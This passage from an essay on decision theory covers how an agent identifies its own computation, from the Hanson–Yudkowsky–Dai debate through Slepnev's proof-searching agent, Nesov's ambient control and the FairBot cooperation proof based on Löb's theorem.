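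Rice's theorem limits what an agent can discover about programs in general, but there is still a fact about whether two programs match, and people can still prove it for particular programs. A more serious difficulty is deciding which inputs to compare. If only the present problem counts, then a block of wood with "cooperate" painted on it computes the same function as any agent that cooperates. An agent considering defection would then have to suppose that the paint would read "defect". Comparing the two over many problems excludes the block of wood, since its message never changes. But then someone must choose the range of problems and match one player's inputs with the other's, which brings back the problem of how to divide program from data.

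The ordinary idea of an algorithm lies between code and function. We say that two programs use the same algorithm when they follow the same method, even if they are written in different languages. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no equivalence relation between programs captures this sameness. For example, one program might find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, while another repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. A teacher might say that both use Euclid's algorithm, but an engineer who cares about speed might say that they don't. Sameness of method also seems too strict for FDT, since Yudkowsky puts Gauss's shortcut and ordinary addition under one node.

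All of these standards compare programs, so they apply to brains and predictors only once we know which programs those are running. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this question has far too many answers, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. A rock's exact physical state, for example, is different at every moment, so we can pair its state at the first moment with the first state that a given automaton would pass through, its state at the second moment with the second, and so on. Under this pairing, the rock runs the automaton.

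David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. A real implementation must also behave correctly in cases that didn't arise, such as when it starts in a different state. Chalmers found even this condition too weak, since a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet it, so he required the automaton's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, with the parts affecting one another in the right way. Any portion of the US economy is very unlikely to meet this standard for a human brain, because it would have to contain something close to a working simulation of one.

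This is a good answer to Putnam, but Chalmers's standard would exclude a predictor who relies on accurate notes, because the notes don't reproduce the parts of the agent's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares need a standard for FDT that includes her but excludes coincidental matches, and none of these candidates does both.

### Taking the division as given

Dai agreed that Hanson had identified a real problem, but asked whether the theory had to solve it. EDT takes an agent's prior probabilities and utilities as inputs, and CDT takes causal relationships as well. TDT and UDT could also take the division into program and data as an input. Dai thought people could see the right division in most decision problems, even if they couldn't yet state the criteria they used. Hanson answered that the division rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked which part of him was supposed to be program and which part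 data.

Hanson also held that if identity is central to a theory of how agents should choose, that theory needs an account of how they should identify themselves. Dai replied that CDT needs one too. A causal decision theorist in a prisoner's dilemma could identify with both players and list four options, one for each pair of moves. She would then pick the pair in which she defects and the other player cooperates. Nobody does this, but the expected utility formula doesn't rule it out, because it takes the list of options as given.

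Dai is right that every decision theory starts from some account of what the agent can choose, but CDT's account is easier to check. The player can try to move the other player's hand by deciding to, and discover that she can't. The first machine can't use a similar experiment to find out whether to count its caution level as part of its program.

The comparison with priors has limits too. Two people with different priors often come to agree as they gather evidence, whereas the two divisions in the table lead to opposite recommendations even when every detail of the machines is known. One participant in the exchange complained that "prior" can serve as an excuse to stop investigating. If game theorists had just told players to maximize expected utility given their prior beliefs about their opponents, they would have had no reason to look for Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies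 in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Another commenter proposed a rule for separating program from data. The program is everything that we fully control and can hold constant across all the situations in a problem, and the data is everything else. In an ordinary game, the program is a complete strategy that the player memorizes beforehand, and the data is what she observes during play. If the question is how a company should respond to a market, we can treat the whole company as the program. If office politics matter, an employee has to draw the line around herself, and if she is worried about procrastination, she has to draw it somewhere inside her own mind. Under this rule, the division depends on how we model the problem, so the physical object doesn't have to determine it.

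This rule works well for one player facing a series of situations. It is less useful against a twin, because it defines the program by what the agent controls, and the dispute is about whether the agent should count the twin's move as under its control.

Another suggestion was to start with clear cases. If someone pushes a woman off a cliff, a crash dummy in her place would fall the same way, so the fall isn't the output of her program. But if she writes down a plan and then walks somewhere to carry it out, her walking is an output of her program. These cases rule out the laws of physics as her program, but they don't settle anything about the caution levels.

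### A working test in place of a definition

In July 2026 a defender of FDT stopped trying to define sameness and proposed pragmatic FDT, a variant in which the agent looks for useful matches and decides in four steps.

1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it.
2. It searches for parts of the world that probably match its own decision process.
3. For each match, it finds the decision rule that would be best if the matching process followed the same rule, allowing for the chance that the match is false.
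4. It adopts the best of these rules if that rule beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

A match is an isomorphism, which here means a reversible relabeling of inputs and outputs. Let *f* be the agent's rule for turning inputs into outputs and *g* be the other process's rule. If φ is the relabeling, the two match when

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the answer. The agent doesn't need to know what the minus sign means on the foreign calculator. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but have nothing else in common.

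The agent looks for matches by using the methods people already use to compare programs. It can recognize an exact copy, compare code, or feed two processes many inputs to try to make their outputs diverge. It can also examine a predictor's record, preferably with randomized trials. If experimenters assign people at random to take one box or two, a prediction based on a gene won't follow the assignments.

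Weighing each match by its probability softens MacAskill's problem of sudden flips. Suppose the agent thinks that the prediction matches its choice with probability *r*, and that otherwise box B is full with probability *b* whatever it does. The values are:

- taking only box B: $1,000,000 × *r* + $1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) × *b*
- taking both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) × *b* + $1,000

Taking only box B is better whenever *r* is above 0.001. The recommendation still changes at that point, but the advantage of taking only box B grows steadily as the match becomes more likely.

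The proposal excludes the US economy because no one has found a match between it and a brain, let alone one that a person could exploit. A match that the agent can't find makes no difference to its choice. The proposal therefore allows agents with different abilities to find matches to choose differently.

Under the proposal, the right choice also changes as the predictor improves. If she goes by nationality alone, the agent takes both boxes. If she simulates the agent, it takes one. If the agent can detect whether it is in the simulation, it takes one box there and both in reality. The proposal is less convincing when the predictor is a shrewd human judge. In that case, the agent should usually take both boxes, and she will usually predict this. But by the arithmetic above, even a small chance that her judgment tracks the agent's choice is enough to favor taking one.

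Under pragmatic FDT, an agent starts deliberating without a reference class. It builds something like one as it finds matches, and it can revise its list of matches if a test fails. It still needs standards for what counts as a probable match and for telling a match from a mere correlation. The proposal leaves these standards largely to common sense.

### Deriving the computations from a hypothesis about the world

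Vanessa Kosoy has tried to define which computations a universe runs. She began with infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework she developed with Alex Appel and discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). It modifies Bayesian decision theory to handle cases where the true environment may not match any hypothesis the agent can consider, and cases where the environment can simulate the agent and treat it according to what it will do later. Roughly, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

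Her later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, adds beliefs about the outputs of programs. Each hypothesis covers these outputs, the physical state of the universe, and how the two are related. An operation called the bridge transform then derives which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a program R returns 0 or 1, and is considering two hypotheses about a universe that contains only a lamp. Under the first, the lamp is on if R returns 1 and off if R returns 0, so the universe runs R. Under the second, the lamp is on whatever R returns, so the universe doesn't run R, even if R does return 1 and the lamp seems to display the right answer. The same reasoning excludes the block of wood with "cooperate" painted on it.

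This criterion doesn't require anyone to divide the lamp into program and data, or to list the places where R occurs. But in its original form, the theory doesn't allow an agent to regard running an additional computation as bad in itself, so it can't represent someone who wants to prevent simulations of suffering. It also relies on the hypothesis to specify what the lamp would do under each possible output of R, including the one that R never returns. An agent that is wrong about this will also be wrong about which programs its universe runs.

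## The case against a class: ordinary reasoning about logical facts

In October 2009 Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that an agent doesn't need to know which program it is. He accepted that we can describe one object as many computations at once, but didn't think this was a problem. On his account, an agent works out what depends on its choice by reasoning about logical facts, much as a mathematician would, and never has to decide which other things are copies of itself.

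### From one equation to the rest of the world

The argument starts with the words "this computation" in TDT's rule for choosing. Hanson took them to mean a program the agent runs, while Yudkowsky meant something narrower. Hanson's reading led him to ask how to separate the program from its data.

1. "This computation" names a single equation, the rule for choosing itself. The equation refers to its own result. It is not a name for the agent's whole brain.
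2. The result of the equation is a logical fact. The agent doesn't know this fact yet, because it is still working it out.
3. The agent supposes that the result is a particular act, such as "cooperate", and infers what else would be true, given all it knows about how this fact is connected to others. If it knows that another machine is evaluating an equation that provably has the same result, it infers that the other machine cooperates too.
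4. The agent repeats this for its other options and chooses the one with the best consequences.

None of these steps involves a class. Yudkowsky called the idea that all similar computations have the same output "just a gloss on the real structure". The idea summarizes conclusions that the agent reaches separately, and the agent can use the same kind of inference to draw conclusions about things that nobody would call similar to it.

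Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) gives an extreme example. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that its state at a given moment has property P if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had P a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, the universe lacked P. He can't change or cause the past, but he can take this connection into account when he chooses, even though no list of his copies would include the universe of a billion years ago. Someone who knew that ancient state in full might still not know whether it had P, since finding out could require calculating a billion years of physics.

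Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's worry that an agent might regard the laws of physics as its program and choose as if it controlled every object. The agent learns nothing about the laws of physics by supposing that the equation yields "cooperate", unless it already knows that the laws rule out one of its options. In that case it knows that it won't choose that option and can stop considering it. But if the agent merely suspects that the laws rule out an option, supposing that it takes the option might count as evidence about them, and Yudkowsky didn't explain how to treat such evidence.

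The argument also assumes that the agent chooses by evaluating the equation. This is reasonable for a machine built to do so. People can at best approximate the equation, and Yudkowsky left open what an approximate reasoner should suppose.

### A calculator that shows 6

Yudkowsky defended the third step with an example from outside decision theory, a pocket calculator. Someone who knows the calculator's circuit diagram but not the answer to 3 + 3 types in the sum and sees 6. She can interpret the 6 in several ways, and each implies something different about a second calculator.

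| Interpretation of the 6 | What she can infer about a second calculator |
|---|---|
| 3 + 3 = 6 | If it adds correctly, it will show 6 for 3 + 3 |
| This circuit shows 6 after these key presses | If it has the same circuit, it will show 6 after the same key presses |
| 3 + 3 is even | If it adds correctly, it won't show an odd number for 3 + 3 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | If it multiplies correctly, it will show 6 for 2 × 3 |

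Some of these inferences are more informative than others, but they don't conflict. If she concluded from one interpretation that the second calculator would show 6, and from another that the same key presses would make it show 7, she would have made a logical mistake. She doesn't need to decide which computation the calculator is "really" performing, and Yudkowsky thought that an agent doesn't need to decide this about itself either.

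This answers the puzzle of the two machines with caution levels of 6 and 7 well. When the first machine described them both as running one routine with different settings, it assumed that their moves always matched, but a routine can return different outputs for different settings. When it described them as running two different programs, it assumed that their moves were unconnected, although different programs can return the same output. A sound reasoner would examine what the routine does with the caution level before drawing either conclusion.

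### An implication between unproved claims

Yudkowsky's other comparison comes from number theory. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The Taniyama conjecture, from the 1950s, is about a family of cubic curves called elliptic curves and seems unrelated to the theorem. But in 1986, when nobody yet knew whether either claim was true, the mathematician Ken Ribet completed a proof that the conjecture implies the theorem. Any counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve that can't exist if the conjecture is true. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

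In the meantime, mathematicians could suppose that the Taniyama conjecture was true and conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was too. Anyone who gave the conjecture a probability of 80 percent had to give the theorem at least 80 percent. They didn't need to regard the two as the same statement, or begin with a list of statements that had the same truth value as the conjecture. Yudkowsky argued that an agent can likewise draw conclusions about other computations "without seeing them as 'the same computation'".

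He also noticed that mathematicians treat Ribet's result differently from "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true". Both implications are valid in standard logic, since anything follows from a contradiction, but only Ribet's gave anyone a reason to connect the two subjects. An agent needs to make the same distinction, because all but one of its suppositions about its own output are false.

### The player and the onlooker

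Yudkowsky asked for a specific case in which it matters which computation an agent takes itself to be, given that the agent can make general mathematical inferences. Dai replied with the example of two players who run the same program on different data.

Dai conceded that a general theory of logical uncertainty would make it unnecessary to answer Hanson, because a player could then infer its opponent's decision from its own. But nobody had such a theory, so in his example the choice of computation still mattered for existing agents. The example wasn't quite what Yudkowsky had asked for, because Yudkowsky had assumed that agents could make these inferences.

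Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty does not come from TDT. An onlooker who knows part of two players' source code and learns what one of them chose must still decide what to infer about the other, although she isn't playing and has no reason to ask which computation she is.

Suppose the onlooker is considering the two machines with different caution levels, 6 for the first and 7 for the second. Their routine calculates a threshold, and each machine cooperates if its caution level is no higher than that threshold. The onlooker has read this much of the code but hasn't calculated the threshold, and she considers every whole number from 1 to 10 equally likely. If she learns that the first machine cooperated, the threshold must be at least 6. The second machine cooperates if the threshold is at least 7, which is true for four of the five remaining numbers, so she gives it an 80 percent chance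 of cooperating. If she learns that the first machine defected, the threshold is at most 5, so the second machine must have defected too.

If the first machine can use the same probabilities, cooperating is worth $800,000 to it and defecting is worth $1,000. More generally, let *s* be the probability that the other player cooperates on the supposition that the agent cooperates, and *t* the probability that it does so on the supposition that the agent defects. Then:

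- cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *s*
- defecting is worth $1,000,000 × *t* + $1,000

Cooperating is better whenever *s* − *t* is greater than 0.001. Hanson's two ways of dividing the machine amount to setting this difference to 1 or 0, but for this routine it is 0.8.

The onlooker's example shows that the problem of what to infer about the other player isn't peculiar to decision theory, but it doesn't show that a player can draw all the same conclusions as the onlooker. The onlooker infers the first machine's threshold from its move, and TDT's surgery prevents a player from inferring the causes of a supposed output in this way. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an agent can't treat an output it merely supposes exactly like one it has observed. He counted this among TDT's own problems, along with the question of which agent moves first when each is reasoning about the other.

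### Cooperation as a conclusion

Two months before the exchange with Hanson, Drescher had suggested a way of stating TDT that doesn't begin with an agent identifying itself with its copies. In a comment on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he wrote that the original wording seems to require an agent to see itself as an abstract computation with many instances. He found this plausible for nearly exact copies, but less so for a single prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. At some level of abstraction both men use the same decision procedure. But each wants points for himself, and the abstract procedure has no such bias, so Drescher hesitated to say that he was that procedure.

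Drescher preferred to think of himself as a particular person and to reason that if he cooperates, so does Yudkowsky. "I am you as you are me" is then a metaphorical conclusion about the game, which the agent doesn't have to believe at the start. Drescher thought this version also suited people better, since they tend to ask about the consequences of their own acts and would need persuading before they adopted TDT.

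Drescher's talk illustrates the reasoning with smaller sums. Each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Both players care only about their own payoff, both can find the correct solution, and each knows this about the other. Whether the correct solution is "cooperate" or "defect", both will find it, so each compares $99 with $1 and cooperates.

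Drescher compared this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by adding the numbers oneself. The prediction requires only that both people add the same numbers and are good at addition, so it works even if one uses a pencil and the other an abacus.

However, Drescher considered his version equivalent to Yudkowsky's. His agent no longer has to identify with the computation that both players approximately implement, but that common computation still explains why their moves match.

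An agent could do without even this by proving that the moves match. Suppose both players use the same formula, each with its own utility function, and swapping their names leaves the payoffs and their beliefs unchanged. Then each step in one player's calculation has a counterpart in the other's, so if one ends in "cooperate", the other does too, even though the calculations are different. Real players will seldom meet these conditions. Drescher admitted in his talk that such symmetry may be rare, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of players with more limited rationality.

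### Consistent inferences can still be insufficient

A sound reasoner never derives a falsehood from true premises, so it can't reach conflicting conclusions from two true descriptions of the same machine. Yudkowsky relied on this consistency in the calculator example. But a reasoner with limited time may reach a conclusion from one description and not from the other. Yudkowsky said he might learn different things "at first" from different interpretations of the displayed 6.

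Suppose an agent faces a twin whose program is its own translated into another programming language. If someone tells the agent this, it infers that the twin's move will match its own, and it cooperates. If it receives only the translated code, a million lines long, and has an hour to decide, it may find no connection between the twin's move and its own. It might then estimate that the twin has a 50 percent chance of cooperating, whatever the agent does. On that estimate, cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting is worth $501,000, so the agent defects. If the twin is equally puzzled, both defect and get $1,000 each.

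The agent's beliefs are consistent in both cases, but its choice depends on how someone described the twin. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, writing that an agent might fail to recognize things similar to itself, and that they would all do worse because their reasoning was weaker.

The Taniyama conjecture is a real example of the same weakness. For decades, mathematicians who supposed that the conjecture was true had no reason to conclude anything about Fermat's Last Theorem. The conjecture implied the theorem all along, but they didn't contradict themselves by failing to see this.

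An agent making a choice can also miss a connection without noticing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote a short program for the coin game in which a predictor asks for $100 on heads. When the coin lands tails, the program calls a separate function to predict what the agent would do on heads, rather than calling the agent's own code. The agent must look inside this function to estimate its accuracy. With $10,000 at stake on tails, paying is worthwhile if it makes the function more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment. An agent that finds no connection between its output and the function keeps its $100, and it can't tell from its own reasoning that it has missed something.

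Requiring the agent's probabilities to be coherent would not be enough either. The usual rules require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A limited reasoner can't always obey this rule, because it would have to notice every implication. Some philosophers have proposed applying the rule only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but this leaves open which probabilities to use while the reasoner only suspects one. Drescher suspected that an agent could satisfy one proposed criterion for coherent probabilities and still get into trouble. If so, the agent's probabilities would have to meet some further condition.

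An agent with unlimited computing power would have a different problem. It would see every connection, but it would also see what its own program was going to return, so it would know that any supposition of a different output was false. Yudkowsky's method is for reasoners that can find the important connections before they know their own output.

Even with these limits, inference improves on the situation Hanson described, in which two machines could know every detail of each other's code and still have no way to decide whether they counted as the same program. If the question is instead what one output implies about the other, further study can help. The twin with the translated program chooses badly because it doesn't know a fact that it could discover with more time.

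### The missing module

All of this depends on a part of the agent that nobody knew how to build in 2009. Yudkowsky wrote that TDT assumes a "magic module" for reasoning about impossible worlds, using the word "magic" to remind himself which parts of a theory he didn't understand. He complained that academic decision theorists tend to hide such gaps, citing the philosopher James Joyce's book on CDT, which takes all its counterfactual probabilities as given. The strength of Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson therefore depends on how likely it is that such a module can be built.

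Another participant asked whether he had at least defined the module's type. A programmer can specify a function's inputs and outputs without writing the function, then check that the rest of the program fits. The "true" operator that Yudkowsky and Soares left undefined in 2017 is roughly this kind of unwritten function.

Yudkowsky had already divided the module into two parts in a discussion with Dai below *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. One part invents a causal graph, and the other works out how the graph changes when the agent supposes a particular output. Pearl had supplied rules for the second part, but Yudkowsky still described the first as magic. On this view, the processes below the output node form a reference class, but the agent infers that class and doesn't need it as a premise. Yudkowsky added that it would be "very interesting" if Dai could find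 a way to handle purely logical uncertainty without causal graphs.

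## Agents that find their own dependencies by proof

Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson relied on a module that nobody could build. Within a year, Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in the same online discussions, wrote a complete algorithm for a restricted version of the module's task. His agent works out what depends on its output by searching for mathematical proofs, without a list of its copies or a causal graph.

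### What Dai left to intuition

Slepnev was building on Dai's original proposal for UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the agent's program S a list of programs that it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which might describe the universe. A utility function rates every combination of ways these programs could run, and S returns the output Y that maximizes

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

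where E₁ is a complete run of P₁, E₂ is a complete run of P₂, and P_Y gives the probabilities that S assigns to these runs if it returns Y.

P_Y is the difficult part. Tracing the calls to S gives an output's "computational consequences", in Dai's term, but P_Y must also cover the output's logical consequences for programs that never call S.

In one of Dai's examples, only the calls to S matter. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program calls S with the history of draws so far and treats the output as the probability that the next ball is red. It scores these predictions with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. S can trace the calls for every possible order of draws and conclude that it should return the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 at first, and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would get the same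 numbers by updating on each draw, although S never explicitly updates.

In Dai's coin game, the predictor uses a separate function, so calls are not enough and the agent has to use the "mathematical intuition" module. An agent built only from Dai's instructions about calls would have a reference class, consisting of the calls to S on that input. An agent without that class would also need the module.

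### Slepnev's algorithm

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, replaces the module with a search for proofs. There are two deterministic programs, and neither takes any input. The agent's program, agent(), returns a number that stands for an act. The world program, world(), calls agent() and returns the agent's utility. The agent can read the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, 1 stands for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes:

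```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box_a + box_b
    else:
        return box_b
```

The call that sets box_b represents the prediction, and the call below it represents the choice. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
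2. It keeps every proof whose conclusion has the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", where A is an act and U is a number.
3. When the search ends, it finds the conclusion with the largest U and returns the corresponding A.

The proofs it needs in Newcomb's problem are short. Each supposes a value for agent() and works through the code of world():

| | Supposing agent() == 1 | Supposing agent() == 2 |
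|---|---|---|
| box_a | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| box_b | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Does the agent take both boxes? | No | Yes |
| world() returns | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The agent has now proved that "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000" and that "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000". It returns 1 and gets the million.

Both proofs require only that agent() has the same value in both places, as *x* does when it occurs twice in an equation, and neither uses the code inside agent(). The agent doesn't need to determine whether the predictor's simulation is a copy of itself, or which of the two calls is "really" its own.

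### Why the impossible supposition does no harm

Since the agent returns 1, the statement "agent() == 2" is false, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything. It is therefore true that if agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion. An agent that found a proof of this would take both boxes, so we need to know why this agent doesn't find one.

Suppose the search proved some conditionals in which an action leads to a payoff above 1,000,000. The agent would take the action with the highest payoff, which would make that conditional's premise true. If the conditional were true, world() would return that payoff. But world() never returns more than 1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent can't find such a proof.

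The same reasoning explains why the agent always gets what it expects from the act it chooses. Most of the conditionals it proves have false premises, but the one it acts on has a true premise, because it returns the act that the premise describes.

The agent can't derive a contradiction from the act it rejects either. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and also that doing so yields 2,000. From these it could prove that it doesn't take both boxes. In a few more lines, it could prove that taking both boxes yields any amount, and it would then take both boxes, contradicting what it had just proved. So the agent can prove only one utility for each act, provided the extra lines fit within the maximum proof length. To the agent, the rejected act looks like an ordinary possibility with definite consequences, although it is logically impossible.

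An observer who assumes that PA is consistent can use this argument to predict that the agent will return 1. The agent can't use the argument to prove this itself, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The agent can't prove what its choice will be, except perhaps with a proof so close to the maximum length that it has no room to draw further conclusions. If it could prove with room to spare that it will return 1, it would again be able to prove anything about returning 2.

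Yudkowsky's method required an agent that didn't yet know its own output, and it was unclear how a very powerful reasoner could not know it. Slepnev's agent can read both programs in full and search through proofs of any length we choose, yet it still can't rule out the acts it won't take.

The guarantee covers only the act the agent chooses. If the agent proves that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000, it will return 2 and receive 1,000. The argument does not show that it would have received 5 by returning 1.

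A commenter on Slepnev's post showed why this would matter if we went back to probabilities. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. A badly designed intuition module assigns 99 percent probability to "returning 1 yields 1" and 99 percent to "returning 2 yields 5", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because its premise is false, so we couldn't detect the fault by checking whether the module's confident claims were true. Requiring proofs rules out this module, but an agent can also go wrong by finding a spurious proof, which is a valid proof of a conditional that is true only because the agent won't take the action in its premise.

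The method also works only for suppositions about the agent's own output. If the agent supposes something false about another program, it may be able to prove that the supposition is false, and nothing about its own choice prevents this. It can then derive any conclusion from the contradiction.

### A predictor with different code

The agent could solve this version of Newcomb's problem more simply by replacing every call to agent() with a constant, running world() for each possible constant, and choosing the constant that gives the best result. When a commenter asked what the proof search added, the answer was "Admittedly, not much", except that the agent would notice if world() called some other program that provably returned the same value as agent().

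Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev had credited, made this exception his main example. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one call in the world program and names the result world2():

```
def world2():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box_a + box_b
    else:
        return box_b
```

The predictor now runs agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but otherwise needn't resemble it. Suppose the agent can prove that the two outputs are equal.

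An agent that substitutes constants finds only one call to agent(), the one that represents its choice. It doesn't replace the call to agent2(), so box_b has the same value, *b*, whichever constant it tries. Returning 1 yields *b* and returning 2 yields *b* + 1,000, so the agent returns 2 whatever *b* is. Since agent2() also returns 2, *b* is 0.

An agent that searches for proofs supposes that agent() returns 1, infers that agent2() returns 1, and continues through the code as before.

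| Method | Value of returning 1 | Value of returning 2 | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting at calls to agent() | *b* | *b* + 1,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Searching for proofs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The substituting agent reasons just as a causal decision theorist would. We could correct it by adding agent2() to the list of places where it substitutes, but we would need a reason to do so. If the reason is a proof that agent2() agrees with agent(), an agent that can find the proof doesn't need the list.

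Nesov also considers a version, world3(), that receives the agent's act as an explicit input while the predictor still runs agent2(). The problem is the same, but writing it this way makes it easy to think that the agent controls only the input. Nesov recommends instead putting everything into a single program with no inputs, forgetting where the pieces were joined, and leaving the agent to work out how the result depends on its choice.

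This is possible because a call to agent() is not a true input. We could replace each call with the code of agent(), and then no part of the world program would be marked as the agent's. Nesov notes that we could even replace the remaining call in world2() with a third program that provably agrees with agent(), which would leave no calls to the agent in the world program. An agent that substituted constants would then have nothing to replace and would rate both acts equally, but an agent that searched for proofs would still return 1.

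Nesov explains how an agent can control the output of a world program that takes no inputs, even though such a program has only one possible output. The agent usually can't infer that output in advance, but it can settle whether a statement about what agent() returns is true without first discovering the answer. By doing so, it also settles everything that follows from that statement, including the world program's output.

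Nesov calls this "ambient control" because the agent can affect the outcome through anything it can connect to its decision. In his words, "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of its work is to find out how it exerts control. Nobody has to give it a list of copies or describe the worlds in which it acts differently, since those worlds appear as it reasons about the actual world.

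The drawback is that the agent needs a proof. If it can't prove that agent2() agrees with agent(), or work out what agent2() returns in some other way, it can't prove an exact utility for either act, so Slepnev's algorithm has no utilities to compare. An agent that started with agent2() on a list of correlated copies would have taken the million.

### Cooperating without a list

In Nesov's example, we assumed that the predictor's program agreed with the agent's. It is harder to see how deduction could establish agreement between two programs when each decides what to do by reasoning about the other. The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma in which each program receives the other's source code before it moves.

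Several researchers independently found a program that cooperates with itself in this game. It compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. But if two programmers write CliqueBot in slightly different ways, the two versions will defect against each other.

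We could give CliqueBot a longer list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that such a program still "takes a predefined circle of mutual cooperators as given". That circle is a reference class, and someone outside the program has to choose its members.

Barasz and colleagues wrote a program, FairBot, that uses proofs to decide whether to cooperate with a given opponent. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot. Using proofs avoids a problem with running the opponent's code, which is that when two programs try this on each other, each runs the other running it, and neither finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes another way around this problem, in which each program has a small chance of moving without running its opponent.

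The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They could both cooperate, but it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect.

### Löb's theorem

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any arithmetical statement *P*, let □*P* be the statement that *P* has a proof in PA. (This box is unrelated to the arrow □→ in TDT's formula.) PA can express □*P* because we can encode proofs as whole numbers.

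We might expect PA to prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, since this just amounts to trusting its own proofs. Löb showed that it does so only for statements that it already proves:

If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □*P* → *P*, and we add the denial of *P* to PA as an axiom. The new system proves that *P* is false, so it also proves that PA contains no proof of *P*. If PA contains no proof of *P*, adding the denial of *P* can't produce a contradiction. This argument can be carried out in the new system, so the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The denial of *P* therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves *P*.

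Slepnev had used a puzzle of this kind in an earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice*. A program searches for a proof that it returns 1, then returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. The program returns 1, although both outcomes look consistent. To see why, let *P* be "this program returns 1", and suppose for simplicity that the program can search through proofs of any length. PA can prove from the code that if a proof of *P* exists, the program will find it and return 1. This is □*P* → *P*, so by Löb's theorem PA proves *P*, and the program finds the proof.

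### Two differently written FairBots

The argument for FairBot, which Slepnev was the first to find, is similar. Suppose two programmers independently write FairBots, called FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let *A* be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and *B* be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can then prove each of the following.

1. □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A*. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, and PA can verify this by examining their code.
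2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two parts of step 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require comparing the two programs' code or assuming that they will make the same move. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can be written in different languages. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

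Drescher wanted this kind of reasoning when he said that "I am you as you are me" should be a conclusion about the game. The older argument for cooperating assumes that the two players are alike. The FairBots don't need that assumption, because they examine what each program does and prove that both will cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation in showing that a pair of FairBots is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither owner can gain by switching programs alone. With the payoffs used earlier, each owner gets $1,000,000. If one owner switched to a program that defected, the remaining FairBot could not prove that its opponent would cooperate, so it would defect too, and the owner who switched would get only $1,000.

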